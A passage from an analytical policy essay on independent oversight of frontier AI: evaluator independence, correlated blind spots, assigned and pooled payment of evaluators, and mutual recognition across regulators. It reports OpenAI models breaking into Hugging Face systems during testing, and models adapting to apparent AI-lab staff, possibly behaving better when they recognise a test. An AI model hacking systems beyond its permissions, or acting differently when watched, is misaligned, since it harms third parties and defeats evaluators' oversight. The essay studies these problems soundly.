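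Family ties have also attracted attention. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

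Most of this evidence concerns evaluators' ties to developers. It is better evidence about organizational independence than about ρ, because friends can disagree and two people with the same former employer may use quite different methods. Nobody has measured how often these evaluators miss the same dangers.

Shared views about which risks matter are probably more important than shared friends, because they can lead every evaluator to leave out the same subject. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, along with misuse, unintended behaviour and theft. But Kalkar and colleagues complain that current American proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks at frontier companies. If every evaluator looks for help with bioweapons and none looks for emotional dependence, they will all miss emotional dependence, however many evaluators there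 are.

Some correlation between evaluators' errors comes from the models and would remain even if the evaluators had nothing in common. Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they believe they are talking to, according to Krywko. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI laboratories. If a model also behaved better whenever it recognized a safety test, two unrelated teams could both pass it. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, so such shared errors are becoming harder to detect.

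Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would help with some of these problems but would exclude, at least for a while, some of the people who know most about frontier systems. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum's standard because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

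### Will demand bring in more people?

The dilution argument is based on a fixed number of experts. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that a federal requirement for independent verification would create a new field, attracting engineers, cybersecurity researchers and auditors, and denies that technical talent is what is lacking. Signs of such a field are already visible. Besides Accenture, the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, and an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR.

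A new team can be useful even if it is much less skilled than the strong body, provided nobody leaves the strong body to train or manage it. If the strong body missed 10% of dangers and the new team caught only a third of those, the share missed would fall to about 6.7%. A team from banking or industrial safety might catch that many because its habits differ from those of the existing evaluators, though it would probably do badly as their replacement.

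The reply to the dilution argument is much stronger for 2030 than for the audits due in the next year or two. Irwin reports that training may take longer than many people realize, and that developers often hire away people with both technical and governance skills. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that allows for a shortage. Jacobs says the government would do some of the checking until enough IVOs exist. But the government would need experts too, and CAISI would first have to find them.

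Miles Brundage suggests a quicker solution: building "dream teams" from an existing audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. This meets the need for a minimum team without requiring any single organization to employ every kind of expert. But each dream team is still one overseer, and if two of them borrowed the same specialist for the hardest part of the work, both would depend on that person's judgement.

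### Leaving part of the work to AI

AI tools can also help the few available experts do more by running thousands of tests, reading the records and picking out suspicious passages for people to check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, which would also make the results easier to reproduce.

However, two overseers that use the same tool may share its mistakes, such as the leniency of the AI judges in the international exercise on agents. Suppose both overseers use the same AI judge to choose which records a person reads, and the judge discards all the important evidence for 10% of dangerous systems. Both overseers will miss those systems, so together they can do no better than the one strong body in the example, even if their staff have nothing in common.

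The two overseers could reduce the risk by using judges from different developers and having people read a random sample of the records that the judges discarded. Reading the sample would take some of the labour that the tool had saved, but it would be worthwhile because otherwise neither overseer would find out what its judge was missing.

### One specialist for each risk

Specialization seems to avoid dilution altogether. If SecureBio examines biological risks and Apollo Research looks for deception, neither needs the other's experts, and the developer doesn't have to repeat the same test. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 are with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a blind spot at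 METR could affect the checks on both companies.

But if overseers specialize in different risks, only one of them checks each risk. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's results from those that add expertise the developer lacks. A similar distinction applies between overseers, because a second biologist can catch the first one's mistakes but an expert on hacking usually can't.

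Suppose two bodies have to cover biological and cyber risks. If each takes one area and misses 10% of the dangers in it, 10% of all dangers get through. If both cover both areas, their attention is divided and each may miss 20%, so the share that both miss is again 4% at ρ = 0 and 12% at ρ = 0.5. For any particular danger, two specialists are equivalent to the one strong body, so the break-even correlation is still 0.375. Specialization is therefore better when generalists would make similar mistakes, which is fairly likely because today's evaluators share a background. But a company that announces four specialist evaluators has had each risk area checked only once.

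Specialists may also miss some dangers that span their fields. A model might be unable to design a pathogen but able to break into a laboratory's computers and steal a design. The biologists could reasonably pass it, and the cybersecurity team might record the hacking skill without considering what it could be used to steal.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organizations across the main areas of risk and to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ. Evaluators with entirely separate areas would have few conclusions to compare, so the second request is useful only if the areas overlap. Complete duplication would be expensive, but a specialist in one area could read the evidence from another and question the reasoning without repeating the tests. They might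 notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results, or ask the biologists about stolen designs. Finding a skill that the original tests missed would still require a second team with the same scarce expertise.

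## Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer

A developer that hires four specialists still chooses them, and often controls what happens to their reports. To get a good verdict, it can approach several evaluators and pick the one that seems most likely to give it, let that evaluator hope for more work, drop engagements that go badly, and publish the best result. Blocking all of these steps requires a different rule for each.

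### Assignment and pooled payment

Assigning evaluators to developers stops developers from choosing lenient ones. In the earlier example, four of the five evaluators miss 10% of dangerous systems and one misses 60%. A developer that knows their reputations picks the lenient one. If a public body draws a name by lot instead, the expected miss rate falls from 60% to 20%. Assigning work by past accuracy could lower it to 10%, but only if the body knows which evaluators are accurate. A lottery doesn't need that information and leaves less to lobby over, but its expected miss rate is only as low as the average for the evaluators on the list.

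The draw also has to be final. Suppose the developer may reject one name without giving a reason. It has a 20% chance of drawing the lenient evaluator on the first draw. If it draws anyone else, it rejects that name and has a 25% chance on the second draw. The lenient evaluator then gets the job 40% of the time, and the expected miss rate rises from 20% to 30%.

Assignment also changes evaluators' incentives. If an evaluator loses no future work by writing a harsh report, even a small risk of being caught writing a dishonest one should be enough to keep it honest.

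Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer works less well if the developer still pays the evaluator, because the developer can pay late, dispute the hours or argue about the fee. With a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account and someone else pays the evaluators. That removes the developer's control over the fee, but a developer could still offer an evaluator profitable consulting work, so the rules would have to ban that separately.

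Paying evaluators from a pool does little unless they are also assigned to developers, because an evaluator chosen by a developer still depends on that developer to choose it again. A pool would also change little for METR, which already refuses payment for its risk assessments but depends on companies for access.

### Disclosing every engagement

A disclosure duty stops the developer from hiding failed attempts. The developer would register each engagement before the evaluator sees the model, and later report how it ended. In the earlier example, a single pass lowered the chance that a system is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%. If a reader also learns that a second evaluator with unrelated errors objected, the chance rises to 8.6%, above the original 5%.

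American securities law has a rule of this kind for financial auditors. Under Item 304 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K, a listed company that changes auditors must disclose certain recent disagreements with the old one. It must also disclose whether it consulted the new auditor beforehand about how to account for a particular transaction or what opinion to expect. The old auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's statements. An AI rule would need similar provisions, because a developer can learn a lot about how lenient an evaluator is by talking to it before hiring it.

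Such a duty might discourage some useful testing, because a company may hesitate to invite an outsider to try an experimental method if it must announce every failed attempt. Evaluators also leave for innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff. Letting both sides state why an engagement ended would help, although a developer and an evaluator who hope to work together again may agree on a bland explanation.

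### The lower of two, the middle of three

Rules can also limit what a developer gains from a favourable result. Bank regulators have similar rules for when credit rating agencies disagree. The Basel Framework, the international standard for bank capital, assigns riskier loans and securities a higher "risk weight", which requires the bank to hold more capital against them. If ratings from two agencies chosen by the bank imply different weights, "the higher risk weight will be applied". With three or more ratings, the bank uses the higher of the two lowest weights.

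Under the Basel rules, a bank with three ratings must use the middle one. A bank with five must use the second most favourable, which is too generous by about half a standard deviation on average if the agencies' errors are unrelated. A regulator that wanted the middle result for any number of evaluators would have to word the rule differently. The Basel rules also forbid banks to "cherry-pick" among agencies by switching whenever another gives a better result.

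In the earlier example of scores with a standard deviation of 5 points and unrelated errors, a developer that published the best of five gained 5.8 points on average. If it must submit two scores and the lower one counts, it can submit its two best and still gain about 2.5 points. Only if it has to submit every score does the advantage disappear. With exactly two evaluators, the lower score is on average 2.8 points below the true value, while the middle of three is right on average. (On a test of dangerous skills, the higher score is the unfavourable one, so the rule has to be reversed.)

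A lower-of-two rule requires both evaluators to approve, which gives developers a new reason to choose two who think alike. The rule therefore works best when someone else chooses at least one of them. A middle-of-three rule, like a majority vote, could discard a valid demonstration of danger, so it suits repeated measurements of one quantity better than a search for unknown flaws.

### The Gujarat experiment

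The best evidence that such rules work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

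Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors knew what number the plant needed. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit.

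After two years, plants in the reformed system emitted about 0.2 standard deviations less pollution than the others, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Because reported pollution rose even as actual pollution fell, someone who saw only the audit reports might have concluded that the reform had made the plants dirtier.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got random assignment, central payment and the possibility of back-checks together. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but auditors might have become more careful in the second year anyway, as they learned that the back-checks were real. Random assignment alone would quite possibly have achieved little. An auditor with no reason to please a plant may still invent readings to save money, and back-checks are the part of the reform that would catch this.

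The results are encouraging for AI because the reform dealt with the same conflict of interest that exists when developers choose and pay their evaluators. But a technician can check an audit by measuring a chimney's emissions again and comparing them with a numerical legal limit. An AI evaluator that reports no dangerous skill may have missed one that the same test would miss again. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so auditors could expect steady work from the pool, while frontier evaluators may have only a few developers to assess.

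### The fund administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for IVOs. One body would decide which organizations qualify as IVOs. Under it, a separately governed "fund administrator" would collect the money and assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor IVOs would help govern the fund.

A law would require companies to pay an evaluation fee into a fund in advance. The fee would depend on the company's size and the expected workload, including how many kinds of model the company has, how much they change and how complicated the assessment is. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's fees and budget, and outside auditors would check its accounts every year. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work.

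The amounts need not be large. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their second level of assurance to cost roughly $1 million. At that price, two assessments a year for each of five companies would cost $10 million in total. Each company would pay $2 million a year, plus a share of the reserve and the administration.

IVOs would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms and withdraw when they have a conflict of interest, would oversee the awards. The fund administrator would first check each plan for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing, then compare prices only among bids that passed. If several IVOs qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition under published rules. It would pay the chosen IVO in stages, for example when the IVO finished collecting data and when it delivered the evidence.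 The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

A company could object to an assigned IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the IVO's qualifications. This would prevent the company from rejecting an IVO without giving a reason, as in the earlier example, but it could still look for gaps only in strict evaluators. Publishing every objection and its outcome would make that easier to notice.

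The precedents Kalkar and colleagues cite support parts of this design. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, collects compulsory fees from listed companies. This shows that a pool can work, but the fees fund the board, and the companies still hire their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person" and may choose the reviewer itself, but the firm pays the bill directly. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is closer to the design. The US government and vehicle manufacturers fund it jointly, and separate committees supervise and review the research. But it produces general science rather than verdicts on particular companies.

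In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would choose the credit rating agency for each new complex security. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead called for a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted such a system. Supporters of assigning evaluators to AI developers can expect similar resistance, especially from companies that already have contracts with evaluators they like.

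### Who selects and who pays in the American proposals

None of the main federal proposals goes as far as using a fund administrator. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, requires a "very large" developer to "retain" a licensed IVO for continuous assessment, so the developer chooses, but only among licence holders. The bill also requires a separate annual audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. The developer may pay that auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results. The section on IVOs doesn't specify who pays them, and it doesn't require rotation.

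To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, but all its customers for this work would be AI companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts their number at roughly five. If five IVOs shared them equally, each would have one client, and an IVO gains most from leniency when it has only one. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the licence is the main thing they would risk by being lenient.

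The bill is better at preventing developers from hiding results. The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't end the engagement after seeing a bad draft and keep the findings to itself. The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security could also order an additional assessment to check an IVO's findings, and the wording seems broad enough to let the department send a different IVO. For each new model, developers must list every assessment of catastrophic risk they conduct under their own framework, with the results. They might not have to list an informal engagement outside the framework.

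The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license the IVOs. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defends relying on private bodies, calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That agility, if real, is a reason to use private evaluators, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose them. Even with licensing, someone still has to choose among the licensed IVOs.

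Fathom, which welcomed the FRONTIER Act, wants licensed verifiers to compete. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Developers would normally choose their own verifier in such a market, so the threat of losing a licence would have to keep verifiers strict, and that threat is weak if catastrophes are rare.

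According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint would write several state laws, including the one in Illinois, into federal law and then override the states. If Congress copied the Illinois audit requirement unchanged, developers would continue to hire their own auditors. Anthropic's proposal of the same month would screen evaluators for financial interests and personal conflicts, which could disqualify an evaluator but wouldn't determine which one is chosen. Anthropic says it would prefer that evaluators be paid from pooled or government funds, but it pays Accenture directly.

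### Skill, continuity and capture

A developer may reasonably worry that the lottery will assign it evaluators who lack the right expertise. A hacking expert assigned to assess biological risks would waste everyone's time and might miss the danger. The lottery could include only evaluators qualified for the particular risk, but some fields may have only one or two of them, in which case drawing lots changes little. Kalkar and colleagues would allow a consortium to bid with one organization in charge, and the FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract specialized work. Both arrangements make it easier to bring in the needed expertise, but they could also bring the same specialist into every assessment.

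Rotating evaluators takes extra time because each new one has to learn how the company works. The proposed comprehension audit described earlier needs about 160 hours of onboarding for 1,000 hours of work. With two assessments a year, using a new evaluator each time would require about 320 hours of onboarding a year. Keeping each evaluator for three years would reduce that to about 53 hours a year.

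New evaluators may also make more mistakes. *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) examined American companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors in their early years with a client had more often failed to warn of trouble. But these companies had chosen their auditors, and some may have switched to find a more lenient one, so the result may overstate how many more mistakes assigned rotation would cause. As a compromise, American law requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years but lets the firm stay. AI evaluators could follow the same rule, or the outgoing and incoming evaluators could overlap for one assessment.

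The objection about capture is more serious. When each developer chooses its own evaluator, one bad choice affects one company, but a government or an industry that gains influence over a single assigning body can weaken every check at once. In the design by Kalkar and colleagues, the fund administrator would also sit under the body that decides who qualifies, so pressure on that body could affect the administrator too. Less dramatically, the office may simply be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that the bill in its July form would create an "unprepared, underpowered office". Such an office would struggle to judge complicated bids and might keep assigning the best-known evaluator because that choice is easy to defend.

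A public lottery limits the influence of whoever assigns evaluators, since nobody can steer an individual draw, but somebody still decides which evaluators are on the list. Two bodies could each assign one evaluator, or the law could let developers keep one evaluator of their choice and add an assigned one. The second arrangement would preserve continuity and give the developer less to gain from choosing a lenient evaluator, provided the assigned evaluator could object without the other's agreement.

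An assigning body could also choose a second evaluator because it differs from the first, which developers have little reason to do. Kalkar and colleagues would select evaluators for competence, security, capacity, freedom from conflicts and the quality of past work, but not for difference from earlier evaluators. Without that criterion, a committee that scores every bid on technical quality might keep favoring the same approach. The evaluators would then be organizationally independent of the companies but still miss the same dangers.

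Assigning evaluators doesn't stop a developer from choosing its jurisdiction. If Illinois assigned auditors and California let developers hire their IVOs, a company would still need the Illinois audit to comply with Illinois law, but it could advertise the Californian result. Federal law could end the competition between states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft act could override several state laws that impose duties on developers. Ending the competition this way would also remove any state rule stricter than the federal one, and developers could still choose among countries.

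## Mutual recognition: accepting another body's tests or verdicts

A developer that operates in several states and countries may be evaluated separately in each. Under mutual recognition, overseers agree to accept each other's test data, certificates or decisions instead of repeating the work. Both the savings and the loss of protection depend on which of these they accept.

### Data, certificates and decisions

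An overseer that recognizes data uses another body's observations but draws its own conclusions. South Korea does roughly this with medical device factories. According to Bouchra (2026), some manufacturers can avoid a site visit by submitting an audit report from an international programme, but the Korean ministry still reviews the documents itself. An AI institute could similarly take another institute's test records and decide for itself whether they show a dangerous skill.

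An overseer that recognizes certificates also accepts the conclusion that a product or company meets a standard, but it still decides what action to take. Canada, for example, requires device manufacturers to pass an audit under the same international programme, and then decides whether to license each device.

The fullest form of mutual recognition is accepting another body's final decision, so that approval in one place counts as approval in another. Hospitals do this when they rely on a single ethics board, and EU countries did it when they allowed a hip implant to be sold across the EU with a certificate from any notified body.

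Harmonized standards differ from mutual recognition because they give overseers the same rules but leave each free to do its own checking. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows such standards is presumed to conform with the law, as the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. Preemption, in which one law displaces others, also differs from mutual recognition, because a state whose law Congress has overridden loses the power to decide rather than agreeing to accept federal findings.

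### The price of not checking twice

If an overseer accepts part of another's work, both make the same mistakes in that part, so their errors there are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). The effect on safety depends on where mistakes usually come from.

Suppose a dangerous system can get past an overseer in two ways. The test data may hide the danger, with probability d, or the data may reveal it but the overseer misreads them, with probability j. A single overseer then has a miss rate of m = d + (1 − d)j. If two overseers run separate tests, make unrelated errors and can each stop a release, both miss the danger with probability m². If the second uses the first one's data but judges them independently,

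P(both miss) = d + (1 − d)j²

because bad data mislead them both. If the second accepts the first one's certificate, the probability is m, and the second overseer adds no protection.

The table shows the share of dangerous systems that get past both overseers when each has a miss rate of 20%.

| Probability that the data hide the danger | Separate tests | Shared data, separate judgement | Shared certificate |
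|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 18% | 4% | 18% | 20% |

If testing accounts for 80% of the cost of a check, a second overseer that reuses the first one's data costs only a fifth as much as one that repeats the tests. This would be good value in the middle row, where the second overseer still provides more than half of the protection, but not in the bottom row, where it provides almost none.

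Tests of what frontier models can do are probably closer to the bottom row. A second reader of Meta's poorly run hacking tests, for example, might have criticized the methods but could not have known how well the model would have done with better ones. Audits of policies and procedures are probably closer to the top row, since two auditors would read many of the same documents anyway.

Recognizing decisions also encourages forum shopping. If five jurisdictions accept each other's approvals, one mistaken approval is enough for a dangerous system to be accepted in all five. In the earlier example, 67% of dangerous systems passed at least one of five evaluators. Sharing data is less risky because the receiving overseer can see if the testing was inadequate and ask for more. But a developer may still prefer to have its model tested where evaluators are least likely to find problems.

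### Drug factory inspections

American and European regulators inspect medicine factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice. In 1998 they agreed to rely on each other's inspections, but they never fully implemented the agreement. A revised version took effect in November 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration at first accepted inspections by only some EU countries, and added the last one in July 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

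The preparation took five years. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, by the FDA official Abdoo (2019), explains that from 2014 FDA experts watched European officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU. The FDA also had to agree on confidentiality with each regulator and check that regulator's safeguards against conflicts of interest. In the first audit the FDA observed, British and Norwegian auditors examined Sweden's inspectorate (RAPS, 2017).

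By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing information from European regulators. The EU had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at the EU's. The FDA's routine surveillance inspections in the EU fell by 25% in 2019, according to the agency's annual report, quoted in *MRA*. In the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA counted a record 198 inspections by partners under mutual recognition agreements, according to the newsletter of The FDA Group, a consultancy.

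These figures show that the agreement saved inspections, but they don't show whether it was safe. A committee of the US National Academies examined recognition agreements around the world and found what Abdoo calls a surprising lack of data on their successes and challenges. To measure safety, someone would have to inspect a sample of factories a second time and count the problems the partner had missed.

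The regulators were cautious about what they recognized. Abdoo describes them as relying on each other's "factual findings", which is closer to sharing data than to accepting each other's drug approvals. In practice, the agreement still does not cover human vaccines or medicines made from human plasma. European authorities began relying on FDA inspections in third countries only in October 2025, after a pilot, and they decide case by case whether to do so.

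The comparison with AI works best for audits of security and internal procedures, where inspectors also check a company's practices against written rules. It is weaker for tests of models, because factory equipment changes more slowly than frontier models and factory inspectors know better than model testers what can go wrong. If AI institutes also took five years to establish trust, the methods they inspected first would be obsolete by the time they finished.

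### One audit for several device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets one audit of a manufacturer serve several countries. Its full members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, and the EU is only an observer, according to *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*. Regulators authorize private organizations to do the audits. If a manufacturer sells in several member countries, the audit must cover each of them, as Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Global QMS Progress* explains. The program therefore reduces the number of visits without letting a manufacturer choose the easiest country's rules.

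Manufacturers were slow to join. The regulators wanted 330 in a three-year pilot but had recruited only 45 by the halfway point (Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*). At the end of 2016, the programme covered 158 manufacturing sites (Medtech Insight's *More Manufacturers Sign Up For Single Audits As MDSAP Becomes Operational*). Repeated audits may not have been expensive enough to make some manufacturers try something new. Others may have feared that one bad report would reach five regulators at once.

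Canada is the only member to have made the programme compulsory. Emergo by UL's *FDA Publishes CDRH International Harmonization Annual Assessment Fiscal Year 2025* reports that the programme had 15 auditing organizations by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. At a forum in June 2026, Britain and South Korea expressed interest in becoming full members, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026).

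An IVO whose audits several American states accepted would work in much the same way. It would also have the same weakness, which is that companies hire their own auditors. Recognition could let a lenient auditor mislead five regulators instead of one, which makes it more important to supervise auditors and to limit developers' choice among them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, recognition comes close to accepting another country's final decision. The manufacturer's home country certifies an aircraft's design, and other countries validate the certificate, usually after reviewing only selected features. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and foreign authorities relied largely on its work.

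The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so foreign authorities that relied on the FAA were also relying on Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities found in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function. Many countries had approved the aircraft based on this same incomplete account.

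Foreign authorities became more independent after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. EASA, the EU's aviation agency, gave its approval ten weeks later, after completing its own review and test flights. It accepted largely the same repairs but added some conditions. For example, it allowed pilots to silence a stall warning that had gone off by mistake and temporarily banned certain high-precision landings. EASA also said it would review American designs more closely.

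The two crashes don't prove that recognition did more harm than good overall. Flying became much safer during the decades in which authorities relied on each other, and nobody knows whether a full European review in 2017 would have caught the flaw. But a ten-week second review is a small burden compared with 346 deaths.

The chain of reliance is the part of the case most relevant to AI. If a state accepts an institute's report, and the institute has accepted the developer's description of how it trained the model, all three will miss whatever the description leaves out. The comparison is weaker for learning from failure, because crash investigators could identify the faulty software within months, whereas tracing harm from an AI system to a particular mistake in an evaluation may be much harder.

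### What AI laws would accept

No AI law yet uses recognition to exempt frontier developers from a test of their models. The existing recognition provisions either cover other duties or depend on agreements and rules that do not yet exist.

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets assessment bodies outside the EU do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance (European Commission, *Article 39*). It has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 39*). The Act's preamble also favours mutual recognition of assessment results (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*). But Article 39 doesn't itself recognize any country. It is also in the part of the Act on high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, so it would not make an American test of a frontier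 model count in Europe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's, according to the text on CounselStack. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal rules, and then follows them, meets California's reporting duty. The provision has no effect until the office makes a designation, and it covers only incident reports.

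New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar provision, but developers must send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time (Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). Sending the copy takes almost no work and gives state officials a chance to notice what federal officials missed. California doesn't require the federal rule to provide for such copies.

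The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would let a developer satisfy the whole act by following a designated federal regime, provided that regime requires equivalent independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law kept this audit condition, which the California and New York laws lack. Congress has not required such audits, so the provision currently has little practical effect.

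All three states would accept a federal rule but not a federal official's verdict. In California, for example, breaking the designated federal rule also violates state law. The state could therefore examine the same facts as a federal agency and reach a different conclusion. That preserves some of the protection of a second overseer, at least if the state has people who can judge the evidence.

California's SB 813, the law on IVOs, comes closer to recognizing another body's work. Under it, the agency in charge must avoid duplication where practicable, including by accepting audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. An audit for Illinois might then also count in California. Nobody has tried this, since California's criteria are not due until January 2028, when the Illinois audits also begin. If an audit checked a developer only against its own undemanding framework, it would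 be just as undemanding when reused in California, unless the agency set stricter conditions for reuse.

A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would go much further. It would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published certain safety documents and followed their own protocol. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models. Compliance with another state's similar framework would also count. The bill doesn't require the developer to do well in the federal tests, but a state that accepts so many substitutes should at least ask for the results.

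The international network of AI institutes shares testing methods but not verdicts. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the aim of the network's joint exercise on agents as improving testing methods, "not ranking models". Sharing methods could be a step towards mutual recognition, because an institute can't sensibly accept another's data until it knows how the other produced them.

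### One federal law or several state laws

Federal preemption would reduce repeated testing without requiring states to rely on another body's tests or verdicts. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and the draft's own transparency and audit requirements would expire after the same period, according to DLA Piper.

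The best argument for a single federal law is that people in every state face the same dangers. The draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, write, "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." A model built in California can harm someone in a state that has no AI law. Federal agencies also have better access to the technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

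There is also a democratic argument. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, legislators in a few large states would in effect regulate AI for people who can't vote for them. Their rules could also diverge. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and New York's regulator can add its own reporting requirements.

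Opponents of preemption can reply that frontier developers face much more consistent rules than these numbers suggest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model in the same three state laws that Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork". California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and largely the same definition of catastrophic risk. California generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

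Developers can comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule, as long as the requirements differ only in degree. This would fail if one state required something that another prohibited, but the three laws don't seem to conflict in this way. Developers still have to deal with several offices, and both New York and Illinois require disclosure statements and fees, but these burdens are small for companies with revenue above $500 million. The draft act would still leave many other state AI laws in place, including rules on companion chatbots.

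The opponents' best argument is that states can act and correct their mistakes when Congress does not. CSIS describes the states as test beds, where the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 provides for annual recommendations on changing its definitions, since the law is expected to become outdated. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could act on those recommendations, whereas a federal copy of the law might go without updates. The group still wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce safety standards.

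Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove preemption of state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from states with conflicting AI laws. Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

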